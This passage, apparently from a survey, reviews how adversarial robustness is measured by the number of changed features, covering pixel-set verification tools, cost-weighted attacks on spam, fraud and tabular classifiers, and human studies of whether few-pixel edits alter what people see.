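*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check many sets of pixels at once. If no change to a block of 50 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any four of those pixels can, so a single proof covers 230,300 sets of four. The method then needs a small collection of blocks that together contain every set of the required size. For seven pixels, of which at most two may change, the blocks 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367 contain all 21 pairs.

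For each block, a fast program calculates a range of values for every neuron. The ranges are slightly too wide, so the program sometimes fails to prove that a harmless block is harmless. When it fails, the tool splits the block into smaller ones. If the program still fails on a block the size of the budget, an integer-programming solver determines exactly whether that block is harmless. Given enough time, the method always reaches an answer.

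An earlier tool, Calzone, introduced this approach, but it often failed to finish within five hours for a budget of five pixels. Its successor, CoVerD, needs fewer blocks because it takes them from finite geometry. Geometric collections have very few blocks but exist only for certain numbers of points, so CoVerD starts with a collection that has too many points and deletes the extra ones from every block. Any set of remaining pixels that was inside a block before the deletion is still inside it. One collection has 1,508,598 points in blocks of 88,741. After CoVerD reduces it to 784 pixels, the blocks contain 46 pixels on average. CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five, and it verified some images for six pixels within 42 minutes.

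The fast program lets every pixel in a block change at once, although the attacker may change only a few. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) correct this for a budget of t pixels. The program bounds each neuron by a weighted sum of the pixels, and the greedy rule for linear classifiers gives the lowest value of that sum that t changes can produce. The correction made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest problems.

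The improved bound still isn't enough without the blocks. On one CIFAR-10 network, an exact check showed that 61 of 70 correctly classified images withstand every one-pixel change, so the other nine have r(x) = 1. The bound alone, applied to the whole image, could not prove one-pixel robustness for any of the 61.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026) added another way to divide the problem. The tool can fix one pixel and check all the changes that include it and up to four others. A single proof then covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels. If the proof fails, the tool fixes a second pixel and tries again. Before it starts, it tests a sample of cases to predict whether fixing pixels, using blocks or combining the two will be fastest.

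Deng and colleagues tested 11 small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with a limit of half an hour per image. An attack had found no successful five-pixel change for 740 pairs of an image and a network. *FocusBranch* proved that none exists for 641 of these pairs, compared with 375 for the improved CoVerD and 100 for the original. Larger networks and colour images remain difficult. For a network with about 35,000 neurons, *FocusBranch* verified eight of nine images against changes of up to three pixels, taking 13 minutes on average.

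### Changed words, additions and deletions

The ablation formula also works for features other than pixels, such as words. Suppose a classifier labels copies of a 100-word review that each keep ten random words. If someone replaces three words in the review, 27.3% of the copies contain at least one replacement, so a label that wins more than 77.3% of the copies will keep its majority. Lee and colleagues likewise note that their method applies to any fixed-length sequence of symbols from a fixed set.

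In a fixed-length text input, inserting one word at the start of a sentence shifts every other word by one place, so the Hamming distance can be as large as the length of the sentence. A certificate for three replaced words therefore doesn't cover one inserted word.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen explain how to apply their bound to text classifiers that represent each word as a list of numbers. For each position, the method finds the smallest box that contains the original word and its permitted replacements, then lets at most t positions vary within their boxes. The guarantee covers only permitted replacements, whereas ablation covers any word. The boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any word, so a proof can fail even when every permitted replacement is harmless. Earlier methods of this type either let every word change, or limited the number of changes but used looser bounds.

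Some certificates give separate limits for adding and deleting features. This is useful for sparse data, in which most features are 0, such as a list of which words from a large vocabulary occur in an email. If the noise flipped every feature with the same probability, it would add far more words than the email contains. Jia and colleagues cite a 2020 method for sparse data by Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, which uses one probability for turning a 1 into a 0 and another for turning a 0 into a 1.

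Lee and colleagues' argument shows why this leads to separate limits for deletions and additions. Suppose the noise deletes each word that is present with probability 0.6 and adds each absent word with probability 0.01. The label then needs more than about 70% of the noisy copies to be certified against an attacker deleting one word, and more than 82.5% to be certified against an attacker adding one. A label with 75% would be certified against one deletion but not against one addition.

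### How far certificates are from attacks

Levine and Feizi attacked their own smoothed MNIST classifier and needed a median of 31 changed pixels to succeed, although the median certificate was 8. The true median is therefore between 9 and 31. The certificate can't narrow this range much because it can't exceed 11. The attack may also have missed smaller changes, since it used no gradients and tested only 275 images. Even so, the same attack needed a median of only 9 pixels against an ordinary network, so the smoothed classifier's true median is at least as high as the ordinary network's.

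Lee and colleagues measured the gap more directly by trying every change of one or two pixels on black-and-white MNIST images. Their certificates covered 92.1% of images for one changed pixel, while the exhaustive search put the true figure at 95.4%. For two pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%. The certified figures are lower because the certificates must hold for every possible network, including ones far less robust than the one in use. When Lee and colleagues smoothed a decision tree instead, they could use its structure to compute the lowest possible vote share exactly. For one changed feature, this was on average 0.36 higher than the general bound.

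For ordinary small networks, exact checking leaves almost no gap at low budgets. The 11 networks that Deng and colleagues tested gave 1,058 cases in which a network classified an image correctly. Their results divide these cases as follows:

| Pixels changed | Attack succeeds | *FocusBranch* proves the label safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
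| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

Every case is settled at three pixels, and the σ-zero attack had found a misclassification wherever one exists. r(x) is therefore exactly 4 in the 91 cases where the attack first succeeded with four pixels. About a quarter of the cases remain unsettled at six pixels. σ-zero was much weaker on the CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench ranks, so its success here may not carry over to larger networks or colour images.

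Certificates can also show that one classifier is more robust than another. Hammoudeh and Lowd built a CIFAR-10 ensemble of 180 models that provably classifies 41.0% of test images correctly whichever 25 pixels an attacker changes. Zhong and Liu's block attack showed that the same figure for their sTRADES network is at most 26.7%. The ensemble is therefore more robust at 25 pixels, and no future attack can reverse this. On unaltered images, though, sTRADES is about 27 percentage points more accurate than even the ensemble of 115 models.

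## Spam, malware and tabular records, where changes differ in cost

An attacker can usually recolour one pixel as easily as another, so counting changed pixels is a reasonable way to measure an attack on an image. For spammers, fraudsters and malware authors, some changes cost more than others. Some researchers in these fields still gave every change the same cost, some assigned different costs, and some counted only the features that cost little to change. Changing the costs often altered the figures but not the conclusion. Conclusions changed more often when researchers compared the cost with the attacker's gain or ruled out some changes.

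### What a spammer is willing to pay

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each changed feature has a cost, and the costs add up as in the cost-weighted count. Getting a message through is worth a fixed amount, so the spammer alters a message only if some set of changes that gets it past the filter costs less than that. The plain count does not include this value. If each change costs 1 and success is worth 20, the spammer would alter a message that needs five changes but not one that needs 50.

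The experiments used a naive Bayes filter with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Getting a spam message past the filter was always worth 20 to the spammer, but the allowed changes and their costs varied. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got past an ordinary filter and how many got past one designed to anticipate the spammer's best response.

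| Changes allowed | Ordinary filter | Anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words, at 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, at 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms, at 1 per word | 408 | 164 |

Measuring changes in characters instead of words made a difference of only four messages for the ordinary filter and one for the anticipating one. The type of change mattered more. Synonyms were the least effective against the ordinary filter but the most effective against the anticipating one. This may be partly because the synonym test used word frequencies, while the other two tests used only the presence or absence of each word.

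Dalvi and colleagues chose the cost of each change themselves and assumed that the filter's designer knew these costs exactly. Their results therefore show how much the designer can gain from using the correct costs, but not what happens when the costs are wrong.

The spammer and the filter also responded to each other over repeated rounds. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. After retraining, the filter treated words that had helped the spammer in one round as signs of spam. The spammer then stopped using them, and the next retraining made them count as harmless again. A minimum flip count describes one fixed classifier, so it has to be recomputed each time the filter is retrained.

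### Counting words and counting tests

Lowd and Meek expected that removing a product's name would cost a spammer more than removing most other words, but in their experiments they gave every word a cost of 1. Their attacker doesn't know the filter's weights and can only submit messages to see which ones get through. For a linear filter with Boolean features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the output is NP-complete. But if all changes cost the same, their search can find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a polynomial number of queries. The proof relies on replacing two changes with one, and with unequal costs the new change could cost more than the two it replaced.

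The two spam filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model (logistic regression), were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. Each filter's threshold was set to block 10% of legitimate messages. The table gives the median number of words the search changed, with the maximum in brackets.

| Words available to the attacker | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
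| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 (723) | 10 (49) |
| 1,000 common words | 34 (761) | 12 (72) |
| 1,000 random words | 31 (759) | 12 (64) |

These numbers are upper bounds, but none was more than 1.5 times the true minimum. With the dictionary list, the median of the true minimums was therefore above 15 for naive Bayes and at most 10 for maximum entropy, which rules out an inefficient search as the explanation for the ranking. Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the maximum entropy model's larger number of heavily weighted features, which fits the earlier finding that spreading the weights raises the count. They left out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the search found no feature that changed the output. If those messages were harder to disguise than the rest, the table overstates the advantage of naive Bayes.

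Shortening the word list is a crude way of weighting changes, equivalent to giving the removed words an infinite cost. It raised the medians, but naive Bayes stayed ahead on all three lists.

Biggio and colleagues measured hardness of evasion on SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up the results of several hundred tests. They compared one linear filter that uses all the tests with groups of filters that divide the tests among themselves. A group blocks a message if any of its filters flags it, so a spammer has to change the message until none of them does. Suppose a single filter blocks any message with at least 10 warning signs. A message with 12 must lose three to get through. If three filters instead check for four of those signs each and block at three, the message must lose two signs per filter, or six in all.

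They used 75,419 real emails, 55,419 of them for testing, and 549 tests whose results varied between emails.

| Filter | Legitimate email blocked | Spam missed | Hardness of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 0.61% | 3.63% | 1.37 |
| Group of 3 | 0.62% | 5.20% | 3.01 |
| Group of 10 | 0.97% | 5.69% | 3.25 |

Splitting the tests among three filters more than doubled the hardness of evasion but let through another 1.6% of the spam. These averages count missed spam as zero, and excluding it raises them to about 1.4, 3.2 and 3.4.

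The average of 1.37 here is a count of tests, while the medians of 10 to 34 in the Hotmail study are counts of words. A single test can depend on many words, so the lower figure doesn't show that SpamAssassin is easier to evade.

Hamming distance counts the changed features but doesn't measure how hard each one is to change, which Biggio and colleagues treat as a separate design problem. Their experiment divided the tests at random among the ensemble's members, so it is unlikely that one member got most of the easily changed features. But the experiment didn't assign a difficulty to each change, so it can't show how much harder the spammer's task became.

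### Separating cheap features from expensive ones

The exact cost of changing a feature is hard to obtain, but it can be enough to know which features are easy to change. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) call a feature low-cost if an attacker can give it any value with trivial effort, and high-cost otherwise. To help classify the features of Twitter accounts, they collected 6,125 posts offering accounts for sale on an underground forum. Prices rose with the number of followers. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those advertised with longer names. The researchers therefore treated name length as low-cost only from five characters upwards, so the cost of a change depends on the new value as well as on the feature.

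Chen and colleagues then trained classifiers to satisfy certain properties on every possible input. No useful classifier can have such a guarantee for the plain count, because every classifier that isn't constant has an input with r(x) = 1. The properties therefore restrict which features may change or which inputs are covered, or they limit how much the classifier's score can change.

If a classifier has a property called stability, changing a single low-cost feature by any amount moves its score by at most c. The classifier labels an input malicious when its score is at least 0, so if only low-cost features change, more than s/c of them must change to flip the label of an input with a positive score s. For example, if c is 0.1 and the score is 0.35, at least four have to change.

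The bound is useful only if c is small compared with the scores. For Twitter accounts, c was 8. If the usual logistic function turns scores into probabilities, a 98% probability corresponds to a score of only 3.9, so stability alone doesn't prevent a change to one low-cost feature from reversing a confident decision. The high-confidence property guarantees that if the classifier gives an account at least a 98% probability of being malicious, changing any one low-cost feature cannot make it call the account harmless.

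Redundancy goes further by grouping features that measure nearly the same thing, such as the total number of tweets and the number per day. Under this property, changing features in only one group can't reverse a confident decision. This in effect counts changed groups instead of changed features, so duplicate columns don't make a classifier seem more robust.

Monotonicity restricts the direction in which a score can move when a feature changes. For example, gaining followers can only lower an account's score and losing them can only raise it, so an attacker using this feature has to pay for more followers. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that applied the same idea to malware. If adding content to a program can never make it look less malicious, an attacker has to remove something, which may stop the malware from working. A fifth property, small neighbourhood, limits how much the score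 can change when every feature changes slightly, much like an L∞ guarantee.

The training procedure enforces these properties with an integer-programming solver, which searches for a pair of inputs that violates one of them. The procedure then adjusts the classifier to remove the violation and repeats until the solver proves that none remain. The table compares the resulting classifiers with ordinary boosted trees on 40,000 Twitter accounts, 422,672 links posted on Twitter, and 4,000 websites, some of which secretly used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

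| Data | Classifier | Malicious cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Boosted trees | 100% | 0.3% |
| Websites | Four properties, without redundancy | 100% | 3.2% |
| Twitter accounts | Boosted trees | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Twitter accounts | All five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Twitter links | Boosted trees | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Twitter links | High confidence only | 97.6% | 5.4% |

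The ordinary trees for accounts and links satisfied none of the properties, so changing one low-cost feature could reverse some confident detections. The simplest remedy is to ignore such features, but this reduced detection to 79.9% for links. The high-confidence classifier could still use them, but classifiers with guarantees took a median of 29 hours to train for accounts and three days for links, compared with one minute for ordinary boosted trees.

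The high-confidence property holds for websites only because no website can reach the 98% probability at which it applies. All seven features had to be stable with c = 0.1, so the scores of any two websites differ by at most 0.7. A useful classifier must score some websites below 0, so every score stays below 0.7, which is a probability of about 67% under the logistic function.

A classifier may make confident decisions about two accounts, each of which can be reversed by changing a single feature. Both decisions then have a Hamming distance of 1, but if reversing one means buying thousands of followers, only the other violates the high-confidence property.

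### Costs and gains in money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso assigned dollar costs to individual changes. For card payments, they assumed that an attacker could change the type of device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for about $20. The card price came from illicit online markets, and the other two were rough estimates of effort. Changing the card gives a smaller Hamming distance than changing both the device and the email domain (1 rather than 2), although it costs the attacker about 67 times as much ($20 rather than $0.30).

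The attack searches for the largest gain in the classifier's score per dollar. With a budget of $10, which is too little to buy a new card, it reversed 45% of correct decisions about card payments, averaged over three types of model. With no limit, it reversed 68%, so about two thirds of the decisions it could reverse needed only the two cheap features. The search does not always find the cheapest change. Its median cost equalled the minimum, but a few expensive outliers raised its average cost to 1.8 times the minimum.

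Comparing costs with gains had a larger effect for a detector of automated Twitter accounts. With a budget of $1,000 per account, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases, but only 22% of accounts could be disguised for no more than they were worth to the attacker. The detector therefore looks much stronger if the attacker wants to at least break even. The 22% figure depends on the value of an account, which Kireev and colleagues in effect set at $1 per follower.

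For card payments, the attack's success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression than against TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. However, the logistic regression model was only 62% accurate, so its resistance to change was not a sign of a good model. The same is true of nearly constant classifiers that have a high average count.

Kireev and colleagues compared a defence that assumes the same attack budget for every record with one that assumes attackers will spend more on more valuable records. The two offered similar trade-offs between accuracy and robustness when attackers had a fixed budget, but the value-based defence was consistently better against attackers who cared about profit. The study measured the attacker's success, costs and profit rather than the number of changed features, so its results don't directly compare a ranking by cost with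 one by count.

The difference was clearest for home loans, where the fixed-budget defence gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers. In one setting, the attacker made more profit than against an undefended model. One version of the value-based defence reduced the attack's success by 40% without lowering accuracy. Allowing the same number of changes for every record has a similar weakness to the fixed-budget defence, because it protects a $200 payment and a $2,000 payment equally.

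The value of any defence also depends on how much the model's accuracy relies on the features attackers can change. Hiding all of these features lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3% on Twitter accounts, so Kireev and colleagues saw no room for a better defence there. On home loans, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50.1% from guessing.

Many of the prices for changing loan data were also assumptions, such as $1 to raise a stated income by $1 and $100 to temporarily change an official document. Underestimating the attacker's budget could leave the attacker large profits, as happened when a defence trained for a budget of $10 faced an attacker with $1,000.

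### Records that could not exist

Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on each other, but many tables contain them. *CaFA* gives an example from phishing detection in which an altered record describes a web page whose links are 100% empty and 20% external, which is impossible for a real page. To produce a possible record, an attack that sets the share of empty links to 100% must also change the share of external links, which raises the Hamming distance from 1 to 2.

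An attack that changes one feature is especially likely to produce an impossible record when a formula links the columns. Suppose a table contains an account's age, its total number of tweets and its average number per day. Changing only one of these makes the record inconsistent, so any valid change to them involves at least two. In a table of unrelated yes-or-no answers, changing any one answer still gives a possible record. The share of few-feature attacks that produce impossible records therefore depends heavily on the table.

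*CaFA* learns rules from the data about which combinations of values are impossible. It first alters a record to mislead the classifier, then uses a satisfiability solver to adjust the record until it obeys the rules. The learned rules can be wrong. If they reject real records, the classifier can look more robust than it is, and if they accept impossible ones, it can look less robust.

Much of the robustness that earlier researchers attributed to learned rules came from the weakness of the attacks they tested, which rarely succeeded when they had to obey those rules. *CaFA* tested a stronger attack with rules of the same type. It produced records that both fooled the classifier and obeyed the rules in 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60.0% for earlier attacks.

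Researchers still disagree about how to measure an attacker's effort. Of the nine earlier attacks on tabular data that *CaFA* compares, four limit the number of changed features, two limit L2 or L∞ distance, two weight features by their importance to the prediction, and one measures effort in money. Limiting the number of changed features doesn't ensure that the altered record is possible.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, found that some attacks ignore this requirement, some make simple assumptions about it, and others model in detail which features can change, which values they can take and how they depend on each other. The review cites a finding that up to 99% of records produced by generative models broke such rules. These models generate whole records, so the figure does not estimate how often attacks that change one or two features would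 break the rules.

Recent benchmarks have begun to count an attack as successful only if the altered record is valid. *FraudBench* (2026) examines how the test procedure affects conclusions about the robustness of financial models, and it doesn't accept an altered record as a realistic attack if it breaks the rules for financial data. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran the same attacks with and without such rules. The HopSkipJump attack produced records that respected the logic of the table only when the rules were enforced. Enforcing them added little to the running time.

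## Whether people see few-feature changes as small

Researchers who limit an image attack to a few pixels usually assume that the altered image still shows the same thing. Studies with human participants give this assumption little support. Changing about 3% of the pixels in a handwritten digit can turn it into a different digit. A classifier that keeps its output after such a change is wrong, even though its minimum flip count makes it look robust.

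### The same number of pixels, a different digit

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people recruited online to label 25 small images each. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well. If two groups give different labels to versions of the same image, those versions can't look alike.

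The L0 study had 201 participants and used 75 MNIST digits. Sharif and colleagues used the saliency map attack to fool the network, which changed 4.9% of the pixels on average, or about 38 of 784. A member of the team edited the digits by hand to mislead people, changing as few pixels as possible (4.5%, or about 35). The L2 and L∞ studies used CIFAR-10 photographs, and an algorithm made both kinds of alteration. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

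| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-edited digits were nearly as confident as those who saw the unaltered ones (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), so most of them clearly saw a different digit. Confidence fell to about 3 for the photographs altered to mislead people, which suggests that many were simply hard to recognise. The table doesn't show that the count is a worse measure than L2 or L∞, because a person edited the digits and an algorithm altered the photographs.

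Changing many features doesn't guarantee a visible difference either. Sharif and colleagues give two examples in which slightly shifting or rotating a photograph changed at least 3,010 of its 3,072 colour values but left it looking much the same.

An earlier experiment, reported in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), had more reassuring results. The paper introduced the saliency map attack, and 184 people labelled digits that the attack had altered to varying degrees. They were right 90% of the time when it had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), and 71% of the time when it had changed more. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 95.3% in a separate test. The two experiments' results are compatible because the attack picks pixels that affect the network's answer, while a human editor picks pixels that affect what people see. But r(x) covers both kinds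 of change, so if editing 35 pixels turns a 3 into a 5 and the network correctly answers "5", r(x) for the original image is at most 35.

### Outputs that should have changed

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies networks whose output stays the same when the digit changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) is an earlier version of the study.

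For each test digit, they searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts, rotations and resizing. They then tried copying different groups of pixels from that image into the test image, and used an image-generating model to judge which result looked most like the second digit. The successful images differed from the originals in a median of 25 pixels.

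Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues report that at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 altered images and on the original digit for 34, with no such agreement on 18. These figures add up to 107. The text of the paper's earlier version has 48 instead of 55, which makes the total 100, so the method probably changed the digit in about half the images. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

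The table gives two scores for each of six models. The first is accuracy when an ordinary attack may change up to 25 pixels, with the original label counted as correct. The second is how often the model's label matched people's on images whose digit had changed. L0-Sparse was designed to resist changes to a few pixels, and the two ABS ("analysis by synthesis") models were designed to resist several kinds of attack.

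| Model | Accuracy under a 25-pixel attack | Agreement with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 80% |
| Trained against L∞ changes | 0% | 56% |
| Trained against L2 changes | 40% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% |
| L0-Sparse | 45% | 38% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% |

The ordinary network fails completely under the attack but agrees with people most often. Its lead is uncertain, though, because Jacobsen and colleagues report the same figures for the other five models but only 54% agreement for their ordinary network, which would put it slightly behind ABS and the network trained against L∞ changes. The second column is also based on only about 50 images, so each image changes a figure by about two percentage points.

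A comparison within a single network design is more convincing. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one design against L1 changes of increasing size, as a substitute for L0 training. As the maximum L1 change in training rose from 5 to 10 to 15, accuracy under the 25-pixel attack rose from 41% to 59% to 65%, but the networks' labels for the changed digits matched people's labels less often.

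A certificate doesn't solve the problem. The certified network in the study was guaranteed at least 87% accuracy on test digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4, which is an L∞ guarantee rather than an L0 one. On 100 images altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers edited by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that the original label stayed correct, and an L0 certificate makes the same assumption.

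Ordinary test sets may not reveal this failure, because they rarely contain such images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute it to features that predict the label in the collected data but don't determine it. Suppose the correct label is the value of feature A, and four other features nearly always match A in the data. A majority vote over all five is then almost always right on test data. When all five agree, three must flip to change the vote's output, whereas one flip changes the output of a classifier that uses only A. The vote looks more robust, but it is wrong when only A flips, because the correct label changes and the vote's output doesn't.

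### How high the count should be

Let t(x) be the smallest number of features that must change for the correct label of x to change. Suppose a classifier labels x correctly and r(x) is greater than t(x). Then the classifier mislabels some input that differs from x in t(x) features, because the correct label has changed but the output has not. A higher r(x) is therefore better only up to t(x). In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. A certificate covering 20 or more pixels for that 3 would prove that the classifier mislabels the 5.

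Making r(x) equal to t(x) wouldn't be enough to prevent mistakes. Altering 20 pixels can change the digit or only add specks, depending on which pixels are altered, and the classifier has to respond differently in the two cases. A distance that avoided this problem would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With one, a classifier would only need to store one example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example.

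In practice, t(x) is hard to find. An edit that changes people's answers gives only an upper bound on it. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) shows a 6 that looks like a 5 after one pixel changes, but this is an illustration, not a test with participants.

The distance between real images of different classes can be a poor guide to how many pixels an edit needs to change. In Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the closest two MNIST digits of different classes, excluding 1s, are a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 pixels. The edited images needed a median of only 25 changed pixels.

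The earlier MNIST certificates typically cover about a dozen pixels or fewer, so most of them are probably below t(x). These experiments provide no comparable figure for colour photographs. Zhong and Liu trained their sTRADES network against changes to 120 of 1,024 pixels. That is a much larger share of the image than it took to edit the digits, but altering a photographed object may also take more pixels than altering a pen stroke.

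### Whether anyone notices

People can give an altered image the right label and still see that someone has tampered with it. This matters when an attack has to get past a human inspector. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had participants gradually strengthen changes to photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, until they could just see a difference. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

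The position of the changed pixels greatly affected how easily participants noticed the changes. In the cat photograph, the median participant noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a strength of 62 levels out of 255. When the 288 values were around the eyes, the median participant noticed the changes at 37 levels.

Changing fewer pixels sometimes made the alteration easier to see. In the panda photograph, participants noticed a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels when it reached 31 levels, but a change to only the red value of 288 pixels had to reach 57.5. A change to the whole photograph had to reach 9.5 levels, but participants noticed a change to a central square with about a ninth of the pixels at 6, perhaps because the edge of the square stood out.

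The count is a better guide to what people notice when it is very low. Many participants never noticed a change to a single colour value, even at the maximum strength of 128 levels. Overall, though, Sen and colleagues conclude that neither the count nor any of the standard distances matches human perception.

Their participants were crowd workers, not trained inspectors. They were looking for a change and could return to the original photograph at any time. Inspectors often can't check the original, so they might miss changes that the participants noticed. The labelling studies resemble an inspector's work even less, because their participants had no reason to look for tampering.

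People can also detect an attack that changes only a few pixels. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) tested an attack that changes 2% of a photograph's pixels, near the border. When people tried to work out which wrong label the machine had given, 87% of them did better than chance. The changed pixels sometimes looked like a miniature version of the wrong object. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people directly whether images had been altered, but it varied how much each pixel changed rather than how many pixels changed.

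### Explanations that change fewer features

Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision, also use the number of changed features, but nobody needs to hide the changes. Developers often minimise this number because they expect shorter explanations to be easier to understand. *FCx* (2026), a method for generating such explanations, minimises it for this reason.

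*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) traces this expectation mainly to intuition and finds that recommendations range from one or two features to between 8 and 30. It describes a series of studies in which people rated explanations with two or three changed features much higher than those with one. *Features of Explainability* (2022) cites a study in which participants appeared to prefer three or four. These preferences suggest that the smallest change may not be the best one to show people, though they don't affect r(x) as a measure of robustness.

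In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) tested whether people would follow suggestions that change fewer features. They recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan. Each entered personal details for an imaginary application, was rejected, and rated five suggestions for getting approved. The suggestions came from other people's profiles and changed between 1 and 14 features, such as job position, working hours or education.

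Participants' willingness to accept a suggestion was unrelated to its distance from their own profile, whether the researchers measured distance by the number of changed features or by the total size of the changes. Participants were most willing to act on a suggestion at the smallest distance, and about equally willing at all larger distances. The smallest change may have some advantage, but there was no sign that people would rather make five changes than ten. Participants were stating their intentions about an imaginary loan, so they might behave differently with a real one.

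In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as plausibility, level of detail and satisfaction. The researchers compared these ratings with seven computed metrics, including the number of changed features. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining several metrics didn't reliably predict the ratings any better. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, so it could easily have missed a modest preference for fewer changes.

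Two studies also found that simple distances don't fully capture what people want. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings from 206 people and found that an explanation's perceived complexity appeared unrelated to satisfaction with it. A pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found a notable mismatch between common metrics and people's choices. The researchers then interviewed 43 people, partly to test whether each person gives more weight to changes they would find difficult.

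Most of this evidence concerns what people like, which can differ from what helps them understand a model. *Features of Explainability* describes an experiment in which rule-based contrastive explanations made people feel that they understood a system better but didn't help them predict what it would do. The early user studies that found benefits from counterfactual explanations used examples that changed only one feature, so they can't show whether people would have learned more from examples that changed two or three.
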